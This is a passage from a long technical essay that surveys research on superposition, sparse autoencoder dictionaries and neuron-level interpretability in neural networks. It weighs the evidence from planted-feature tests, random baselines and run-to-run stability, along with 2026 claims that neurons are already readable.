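ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ to make $x'$ close to $x$.

The simplest case, with two features and one number to store them in, shows why sparsity matters. The network can store the first feature perfectly and ignore the second, or it can store the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. In the second arrangement, if only the first feature is present, at 0.8, then $h$ is 0.8 and the network recovers both values exactly, because ReLU changes the second from $-0.8$ to 0. If both features are present, at 0.8 and 0.5, then $h$ is 0.3 and both recovered values are wrong.

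Suppose each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, and takes a random value between 0 and 1 when present. If the network ignores the second feature and always outputs its average, the expected squared error is $p/3 - p^2/4$. With sharing and $b$ at zero, it is $p^2/3$, since errors occur only when both features are present. Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below 4/7. At $p = 0.1$, it reduces the error from about 0.031 to about 0.003.

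Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five features were always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

A further experiment required the network to compute with features as well as store them. It had to output the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 hidden neurons. If the network used separate neurons for each feature, it would need two per feature and could handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, it learned to handle more features than it had neurons, though less accurately, and many of its neurons responded to several features.

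This network shows, without relying on sparse autoencoders, that training can produce polysemantic neurons in a network whose features are separate. But we know the features are separate because the researchers built the task out of 100 unrelated pieces, and any network that did the task well had to distinguish them. Nobody has such a list for language. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what to generalize from these networks to real ones.

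They also suggested that networks might be trained without superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Monosemanticity* that their attempts to do this failed. Neurons still had several meanings even when only one could be active at a time, which rules out superposition. The reason is that a neuron with several meanings can give a lower loss, and training reduces loss. Suppose a network has a single on-off neuron and there are four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron fires in only one context, the network can predict the word with certainty there but must divide its probability among three words elsewhere, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires in two contexts, the network always divides its probability between two words, and the loss is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

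### Ratings and interventions in a one-layer language model

Bricken and colleagues instead looked for the directions after training. Their main example was a dictionary of 4,096 features trained on 8 billion activations from the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. They set aside the 460 features that never or almost never became active.

To compare features with neurons, one of the authors rated a sample without being told which were which. A neuron can seem to have one meaning if we look only at the texts that excite it most, so the rater saw examples from the whole range of activation, divided into 11 intervals, and scored each interval separately. The rubric covered four things:

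- how confident the rater was in an explanation of the unit
- how well the activations fitted that explanation
- how well the unit's effects on the next word fitted it
- how specific the explanation was

The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. A score of 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis about the feature or neuron, and the group considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons.

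That is a large difference, but it comes from one person who had worked on the method. An automated test found a smaller difference. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit and then used it to predict which words the unit would make more likely. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 per cent of the tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, but 81 per cent of those on which the feature is active and 98 per cent of those on which it is strongly active. The researchers also intervened on the feature to test whether it affects what the network does. Removing it made the network worse at predicting Arabic, and holding it at its maximum while the network continued a list of numbers changed the output to Arabic script.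 No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the one that tracked the feature most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

The group also measured how much of the layer's work the dictionary captured, by replacing the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction. If $L$ is the network's loss, a measure of its errors in prediction, the share recovered is

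$$\frac{L_{\text{layer silenced}} - L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{layer silenced}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

The 4,096-feature dictionary recovered 79 per cent of the loss added by silencing the layer. For example, if silencing the layer raised the loss from 3 to 4, using the reconstruction instead would raise it to 3.21. A dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5 per cent. These figures are upper limits on what people understood, since the reconstruction uses every feature, including those nobody can explain.

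### Larger models

Huben, Cunningham and colleagues were working on the same idea, and applied it to models with several layers in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024, first released in 2023). A related post, *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, describes automated scoring of 40 to 150 directions from each of several methods, including ordinary neurons and principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Neurons had already done badly in such tests. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, and only 5,203 of the explanations (under 2 per cent) captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity.

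Many people were hopeful, including Chris Olah, who worked on all three of the main studies from 2020 to 2023 and called superposition "primarily an engineering problem — hard, but less fundamental risk". AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, quotes this remark and adds that others, such as the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubted how useful sparse autoencoders would be.

The method did scale to larger models. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers raised its activation far above the normal range, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The dictionaries' reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the layer's activations. About two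 thirds of the features in the largest dictionary never became active in a large sample of text.

The unexplained share was substantial in other models too. Sharkey and colleagues report that when Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI inserted a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4 in 2024, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with only 10 per cent as much computing power. This result is not comparable with the recovery of 79 per cent of a layer's contribution, because loss falls very slowly as computing power grows. If loss is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, for instance, a tenfold cut in computing power raises loss by only about 12 per cent. In the much smaller GPT-2, reconstructions reduced performance by 10 per cent when the dictionaries were trained on text from the task, and by 40 per cent when they were trained on general text.

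The dictionaries' error, meaning the part of the activations they leave out, matters for the question of integration. Bricken and colleagues expected it to consist largely of rarer features, which bigger dictionaries would find. But Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that much of the error can be predicted from the original activations with a simple linear formula, so the dictionaries may be systematically missing some kind of structure. Nobody has shown whether the error divides into parts with separate roles.

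Olah is more cautious in later work about how features act on one another. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) discusses connections that exist only because features share the same space, and calls them a central issue for anyone who wants to explain a model's behaviour in general rather than on one example.

### Sparse features and the models they come from

The early ratings covered small samples, and most later evidence consisted of examples. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison between sparse features and the original units of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1. It uses five collections of text labelled with categories such as parts of speech or news topics.

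First they listed the 80 most active units for each label and counted how many appeared on every list. For the four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38 per cent among Gemma's own units and about 18 per cent in a dictionary of roughly 16,000 features.

A unit that responds to several labels might still respond differently to each, so they also measured how far its activations for the $k$ labels differ. If $f_i$ is the distribution of a unit's activations for label $i$, $M$ is the average of these distributions and $H$ is entropy, a measure of spread in bits, the unit's score is

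$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

This is 0 if the unit responds identically to every label and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. The averages for Gemma were as follows.

| Labels | Original units | About 16,000 features | About 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
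| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Types of name | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The improvement is consistent, though the scoring may exaggerate it. A unit gets a perfect score of 1 if all its activations come from a single label, and a feature active on only a few texts can do that by chance. Greater sparsity also does not always help. In an earlier version of the study, Fereidouni and colleagues found that reducing the number of active features from 116 to 55 lowered the score by 18 per cent on a set of film reviews.

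They also tried to remove one label's concept from a model while leaving the others intact. With methods that weaken a unit according to how closely its activity is tied to the concept, sparse features gave better results than the original units in 38 of 40 comparisons with one method and in all 40 with another. When they switched off the units most active for the concept, sparse features did better in only 19 of 40. Switching them off should have worked well if each of these features had one separate role, so the result suggests that many of the features most active for a concept also have other roles.

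### Easier descriptions and the network's own parts

These studies give good evidence that many directions in trained networks are easier to describe than neurons are, which supports claim (c). Bricken and colleagues' neurons had a median score of 0, but it would have been wrong to conclude from this that the layer contained nothing describable.

It is harder to establish whether the directions are the network's own parts. The best evidence is that a feature's effects on the model's output match the texts that activate it. Bricken and colleagues point out that the autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on their effects, so its training did not build in this match. But a good language model's activations on Arabic text will tend to make Arabic output more likely, because the model was trained to predict the next token. A direction that captures what is distinctive about those activations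 will probably do the same, whether or not it functions as a unit in the network.

The number of features also depends on the dictionary size the investigator chooses. With 512 features, the dictionary had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With 4,096 it had three, one mainly for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384 it had more still. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that all these dictionaries approximate the same ideal set of features at different resolutions. As evidence, they trained a second network from a different random start and found that the typical feature had a close counterpart there, with a median correlation of 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. However, both networks learned from the same text, so the shared features could reflect the structure of the text as much as that of the networks.

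Elhage and colleagues define a decomposable representation as one whose features have meanings that do not depend on the values of other features. High ratings and successful interventions on one feature at a time do not test this independence directly, because a feature could pass both and still change its role when certain others are active. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models consist of features or features are just a convenient description. In 2025 Sharkey and colleagues still thought it unclear whether superposition is a correct account of networks or only a useful one. Researchers could compare a network's directions with the right answer in 2022 because they had invented the features themselves, and later tests of sparse autoencoders used known answers and random baselines for the same reason.

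## Tests of sparse features against known answers and random baselines

Training a sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary whether or not the network has separate features. We therefore need tests that a dictionary would fail if it had not recovered a decomposition the network already had.

### Planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations out of 3,200 features in a space of only 100 dimensions. Each feature $f_i$ was a random direction, and each activation was

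$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i c_i f_i$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and $c_i$ is its strength. On average, 20 features were present at a time. The group trained four types of sparse autoencoder on this data and gave each the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features, which nobody knows for a real network.

The four types differ mainly in how they keep the number of active features low. TopK keeps the 20 largest amounts for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs, so one input can use more than 20 features and another fewer. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one.

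When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, but the other three types recovered almost none. BatchTopK found a close match for only 3 of the 3,200. A close match is a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Yet the reconstructions from those three types explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations, which researchers would normally consider reasonably good. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent.

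A dictionary can reconstruct a feature well without containing the right direction, because several wrong directions can add up to the right one. Suppose a dictionary contains two perpendicular directions, each with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to a planted feature. Together they account for $0.7^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.98$ of the feature's squared length, so the reconstruction is nearly perfect though neither direction is a close match. With a real network, researchers would see only the 71 per cent and could not tell the TopK dictionary from the rest.

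These recovery rates count rare and common features equally, which makes the dictionaries look worse than they would if we weighted features by frequency. In the realistic version, each feature's probability of being present ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and the autoencoders recovered almost only the most common features. The most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all occurrences, and the most common 43 per cent account for almost 99 per cent. So a TopK dictionary that misses more than half of the features could still cover nearly everything present in a typical activation.

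TopK also did best on a second set of artificial data, in which some features tend to occur together. For TopK, the average cosine similarity between a planted feature and the nearest learned direction was 0.64 with 20 active features and 0.83 with 100. For the other three types, it was between 0.31 and 0.50.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, found that a unit in the autoencoder reliably learns a single feature when the unit is active about as often as the feature occurs. They designed a training algorithm that adjusts how often units are active, and proved that it recovers every feature if the data come from a statistical model they specify. A practical variant did better than existing methods on language models with up to 2 billion parameters. Matching frequencies might help with the rare features that most of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders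 missed.

The proof and the planted-feature experiments both start from activations that are sums of separate features. They can show that a method finds such features where they exist. Calling a trained network irreducibly integrated partly means denying that its activations have this form, so researchers also need tests on real networks.

### Random baselines on real networks

To test sparse autoencoders on language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with ones that they had partly fixed at random values. They used three such baselines:

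- **Frozen directions:** the dictionary's directions stay random, and training adjusts only the rule that computes how much of each to use.
- **Nearly frozen directions:** the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
- **Frozen activation rule:** a random rule determines which inputs activate each feature most, and training adjusts only the directions and the activation thresholds.

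The main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. One evaluation, probing, selects the features that best indicate a concept, such as the topic of a news story, and measures how accurately they classify new texts. Guessing would score 0.5. Another evaluation, causal editing, transfers some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The results for BatchTopK, averaged over three runs, were as follows.

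| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Nearly frozen directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen activation rule | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

A language model used automatically written descriptions of the features to predict which texts would activate each one. Its predictions were correct 90 per cent of the time for the fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder and 88 per cent for the version with nearly frozen directions.

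Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders, although the baselines do come remarkably close. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Nearly frozen directions equal the trained ones at causal editing but are 13 points worse at probing with five features. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

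These baselines are also only partly random. When only the directions are frozen, training still determines which texts activate each feature, and labels and probes depend on those activations. A nearly frozen direction can turn by about 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting point. But this freedom to turn explains little of the baseline's success. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers that 0.6 to about 0.3, the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

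Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model instead of the autoencoder. They replaced the learned weights of Pythia models, which had between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original and randomized models and tested automatically written labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. In the larger models, the labels scored similarly whether the weights were learned or random. Scores were near chance only in a control that represented each word or word fragment by new random numbers every time it appeared.

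Most words and topics are absent from most passages, so the input to a language model may already be a sum of a few features. If a layer receives $\sum_j z_j d_j$ and multiplies it by a random matrix $W$, the output is $\sum_j z_j (W d_j)$, which has the same amounts $z_j$ along new directions. An autoencoder could recover those directions correctly, and people could label them, even though the network had learned nothing. Readable features may therefore reflect the structure of the text rather than a division of labour learned in training.

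Heap and colleagues found a difference that the labels did not capture. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, whereas in random models they still responded to only one or a few. They also cite research on chess in which sparse autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They reject the conclusion that sparse autoencoders learn nothing meaningful from trained models.

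### Whether the metrics or the features are at fault

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders. A tie between trained and random dictionaries may mean that the trained ones are no better, or that the test can't detect the difference.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found evidence that some tests of sparse autoencoders are unreliable. He trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations with 16,384 known features and built a perfect dictionary from those features. One standard metric, which measures how much switching off selected features reduces a classifier's bias, ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Probing was more reliable, but on the simplest tasks almost every dictionary scored above 0.99, even though their average similarity to the known features ranged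 from 0.56 to 0.79.

This weakens one of Korznikov and colleagues' arguments. They found that frozen versions of TopK remained competitive on real activations, and suggest that TopK's success with planted features was therefore an artefact of the artificial data. But if these evaluations can't distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones, they can't show that TopK's dictionaries are bad. We don't know how much of a real network TopK recovers.

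If the metrics are uninformative, the original case for sparse features still loses much of its support, because it rested largely on high scores in tests of this kind. Comparisons with neurons have the same problem, because a large dictionary offers many more directions to choose from, and some may fit a concept by chance.

*SAE-Audit* (2026) measures this effect on descriptions of clinical trials. For each attribute on a list, the researchers chose the best single direction using half of the trials and tested it on the other half. The average F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.399 for sparse features, 0.221 for random directions and 0.137 for neurons. Sparse features clearly beat random directions, but random directions account for about a third of sparse features' advantage over neurons. When the task was to predict whether a trial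 would be completed, sparse features were 7.9 percentage points more accurate than neurons but only 1.8 points more accurate than a random dictionary, and the 1.8-point difference could be due to chance.

### Dictionaries from different runs

If a dictionary lists a network's own parts, repeating the training from a different random start should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model, with the same text in the same order, and varied only the autoencoder's starting weights. They then paired the features of one dictionary with those of another and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In dictionaries of about 32,000 features from Pythia-160M, 42 per cent of the features were shared, compared with 30 per cent in dictionaries of 131,000 features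 from Llama 3 8B. Across nine dictionaries from the smaller model, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The unshared features are not necessarily spurious, and some had good labels. If a network has many more features than a dictionary can hold, each run may find a different selection of them. This may still be consistent with the fall in overlap as dictionaries grew, even though larger selections from the same set should overlap more. Small dictionaries may fill up with common features that every run finds, while larger ones add rare features that vary from run to run.

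TopK dictionaries also agreed with each other less than dictionaries trained with the older sparsity penalty did. If two TopK dictionaries had each recovered 99.9 per cent of the same list of features, as in the easier planted experiment, they would have been almost identical. So either real activations differ from that artificial data, or the dictionaries were the wrong size for them.

The best evidence that some sparse features belong to the trained network comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026). They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent of them. The runs agreed more than those of Paulo and Belrose, perhaps partly because these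 dictionaries were smaller.

Removing stable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which were active less often. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automated labels could still score well. Structure in the text can't fully explain the stable features, because the same text produced far fewer of them in the random network. They seem to reflect something GPT-2 learned, but they could be recurring directions in its activations without being parts with separate roles.

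The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 planted features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because different runs recovered the same plane with different axes. If something similar happens in real networks, a whole region may have a role even though no single direction inside it does. A judgment of irreducible integration could then be correct for the individual directions but wrong for the network as a whole. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this mechanism may not account for every unstable feature.

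### Dictionaries of different sizes

Dictionaries also change with their size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries get closer to a canonical list of units, meaning one that is unique and complete and in which no unit divides into smaller ones. They first transferred features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features from GPT-2 had one for the phrase "make sure", but a dictionary of 768 had nothing similar.

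Larger dictionaries had a different problem, which was that some of their features were themselves mixtures. Leask and colleagues tested for this by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. A feature for Albert Einstein combined directions for science, famous people and Germany, among others. The second autoencoder explained about 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. A language model given only descriptions of a feature's components picked the right feature from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing.

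The sparsity penalty encourages such mixtures. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six directions at right angles to one another, and a blue square activates "blue" and "square" at strength 1 each. The penalty for describing the square with those two directions is $1 + 1 = 2$. A single "blue square" direction of length 1 gives the same activations at strength $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about 1.41. If there is room for nine directions, training will favour one for each combination over the six that the network uses.

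Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit their task. This finding weakens the case for overturning judgments of irreducible integration less than poor recovery of planted features does. One set of parts with separate roles is enough to overturn such a judgment, even if other sets would serve as well. But the parts must still explain what the network does. An Einstein feature may be a convenient summary even if the network handles "scientist" and "German" separately.

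### Practical uses

If sparse features were a network's parts, we might expect them to be good for detecting what the network represents and for changing its behaviour. The results so far are mostly disappointing. Chanin reports that *AxBench* (Zhengxuan Wu et al., 2025) found sparse features worse for steering a model's output than either prompting or a direction obtained by subtracting average activations without a concept from average activations with it.

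In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse features as detectors. According to Chanin, the features did worse than ordinary logistic regression, which learns a weighted sum of the original activations, even when training examples were scarce or mislabelled, or when the test data differed from the training data. Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar problems on a safety-relevant detection task in 2025, and announced that their team was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority.

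The steering result may depend partly on how researchers choose the features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select and name features. Steering with these features performed nearly as well as LoRA, which adjusts a model by training a small set of additional weights. They call this a partial rebuttal. Their result shows that the dictionaries contained more useful directions than the earlier test had found, though people had to know what they were looking for.

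These comparisons are also an indirect test of whether features are parts of the network. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, logistic regression is trained on labelled examples of the concept it has to detect. A human concept also may not correspond to a single part, even in a fully separable network. If a network has separate features for capital L and small l, no single feature will be the best detector of the letter L. A perfect dictionary could therefore lose to logistic regression. Still, researchers had hoped for these practical benefits, among others, and their absence removes one possible source of evidence that the features are the network's own.

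### Partial recovery and the inductive rule

The inductive rule needs at least one integration verdict that later work overturned. The evidence for sparse features varies too much between methods and networks to count as one full success. Let $g$ be the probability that sparse features really did overturn a verdict, and suppose that if they did not, the episode tells us nothing about the reversal rate. Laplace's rule then gives the next verdict a probability of reversal of

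$$\frac{2}{3}g + \frac{1}{2}(1-g) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{g}{6}$$

At $g = 0.5$ this is about 58 per cent, compared with 67 per cent if the reversal were certain. Someone who initially expected one reversal in ten would move to about 14 per cent, instead of 18. These figures also hold only if someone had given the verdict, which the history of polysemantic neurons makes doubtful.

We can't simply set $g$ equal to the share of features recovered. The judgment that a whole network is irreducibly integrated still holds if the recovered features explain only some of its behaviour and the rest has no separable parts. A narrower judgment, about only the behaviour those features explain, would be wrong. The stable features of GPT-2 are better evidence against the narrower judgment than against the wider one.

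Poor recovery also gives some support to sceptics of integration verdicts. Three of the four types of autoencoder failed to find equally common planted features. Suppose an investigator chose one of the four types at random, could tell when it had failed, and started at even odds that the features existed. A failure would lower the probability that they existed only from 50 to 43 per cent. This supports claim (c), that a failed search in one basis is weak evidence of integration, and extends it to searches with a single type of autoencoder. It does not support claim (b), that most integration verdicts are premature, because an unreliable search is not evidence of parts.

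## The 2026 return to single neurons

Most tests of sparse features compare them with single neurons, on the assumption that neurons are hard to interpret. In 2026 several research groups challenged this assumption after finding that neurons in recent models were much easier to interpret than people had thought. If they are right, the neurons may have been usable parts all along, and researchers may not have needed to train a second network to find such parts.

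### Circuits made of neurons

A language model's neurons are in its MLP layers. Roughly, an MLP layer multiplies its input by a matrix to get one number per neuron, passes each number through a nonlinear function to get the neuron's activation, and multiplies the activations by another matrix. The layer then adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that later layers take as input.

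Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that could account for a behaviour. They studied subject-verb agreement in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked units by estimated influence on this preference, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the activations of all the others to their averages. If $m$ is the strength of the preference, the faithfulness of the remaining circuit $C$ is

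$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit at its average. If the preference is 5 points in the whole model, 1 point with everything averaged and 4.2 points with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.8. The group also ran the opposite test, which was to average only the circuit and see whether the preference disappeared.

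In earlier comparisons, sparse features had produced much smaller circuits than neurons. Arora and colleagues closed the gap with two changes of method. One was to measure an MLP layer's activations before the second matrix mixes the neurons together, whereas earlier researchers had measured the layer's outputs. This change made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller.

This may be because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons a special choice of axes. Suppose two neurons receive 1 and −1, and the function replaces negative numbers with zero. Their activations are 1 and 0, which add up to 1. If we add the inputs before applying the function, we get 0. We could describe the earlier pair of coupled neurons by their sum and difference without losing anything only because that system had no such function.

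The other change was the method for estimating each neuron's influence. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages a unit's effect over a series of steps between two inputs, and is noisy in deep models. A newer method, RelP, holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed for a given input and needs only one pass. With RelP, about 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave near-perfect faithfulness, matching the sparse features.

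They then asked a version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with clear descriptions, which fell into six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states, and adjusting five of the six groups changed its top answer. These interventions are good evidence that the 23 neurons have roles, but the researchers chose them for their clear descriptions, so the other 234 may be harder to understand. They also acknowledge that a fairly complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

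Some learned features may be individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reproducing one set of activations. Many of the transcoders' features matched a single neuron both in what activated them and in what they added to the output. In later layers, these features accounted for roughly half of all feature activations.

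The features that matched a neuron were also more stable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a dictionary of about 32,000 features twice, about 94 per cent of the matching features reappeared in the other run, compared with about 9 per cent of the rest. Paulo and Belrose had found a similar instability in sparse autoencoders. If that instability has the same explanation, the features that reappear most reliably are the ones researchers could have read directly from the network's neurons.

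Neurons did worse than transcoder features at detecting particular two-word phrases. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's test, the best feature fired most strongly on the right phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, and the best neuron almost never did. Few features matched neurons in early layers. So a model may well represent some things that no single neuron does. But the features that don't match neurons are unstable, which makes it hard to say which of them belong to the model.

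### A second look at InceptionV1

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that the best-known evidence for superposition had been a misreading. He had presented that evidence with Chris Olah and others in *Zoom In*. He calls the new view a "working hypothesis". He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company with an interest in models being readable, but he is also withdrawing a result of his own.

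The evidence included the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. It also responds to foxes' pointed faces, flames and the jets of water from fireboats, and round objects suppress it. The original researchers used an algorithm to generate the image a neuron responds to most. Because the training photographs included so many cats and dogs, the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur whether or not the neuron's response depended on them.

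A description as broad as "V shapes" could fit many mixtures of images after the fact. The flames and fireboats are better evidence for it than the cats and cars that suggested it. A stronger test would be to predict the neuron's response to many new images chosen by someone else.

The other piece of evidence was the circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons. Olah and colleagues thought this stored the car feature for later layers to recover. Cammarata replies that nothing in the network reads that combination of neurons. In Cammarata's account, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera, and they pass this information to the circuits for both cars and dogs. The network would then be combining simple features in the ordinary way. Cammarata calls this circuit "the only one I ever saw" and knows of no other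 published example.

Neither version supports a verdict of irreducible integration, because on both readings the network has separate features.

The late layers of InceptionV1 had seemed even worse than these two examples, since almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and now finds 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. Smaller versions might use one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds.

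The retrained model is a different network, so this result does not show that the neurons of the original InceptionV1 were readable all along. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy. He says that their least legible neurons had expanded to cover related features and were not arbitrary mixtures, and 高 reports that better tools made the original model much more readable too. But part of the improvement came from changing the network, so the earlier judgment of the original network may have been partly correct.

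In an experiment intended to force superposition, Cammarata reduced an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the model from scratch. All ten neurons were readable, but each covered more features. One replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is evidence that networks can save space by grouping related features. However, the experiment is a weaker test of superposition than it sounds, because curves and circles occur in most photographs. Elhage and colleagues' small networks used superposition only for features that were usually absent, and otherwise dropped the less important ones.

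Other researchers disagreed about how much the essay established. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure is about how much of a model anyone can explain, so it could be right even if nearly every neuron has a clear role, because a list of those roles would not explain what the model does.

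### Counting a neuron's roles

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. His unit is the neuron pole, which is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

Counting poles instead of neurons raises the figure. A neuron that responds positively to one topic and negatively to an unrelated one counts as two poles with one topic each, but it would be polysemantic under the older definition. The mechanics of recent models give a reason to count the poles separately. Each neuron multiplies two quantities, and Shabalin and Piotrowski show that its strong positive and strong negative activations respond to nearly perpendicular directions in the input. But the two poles still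 share an output vector, which the neuron can only add or subtract.

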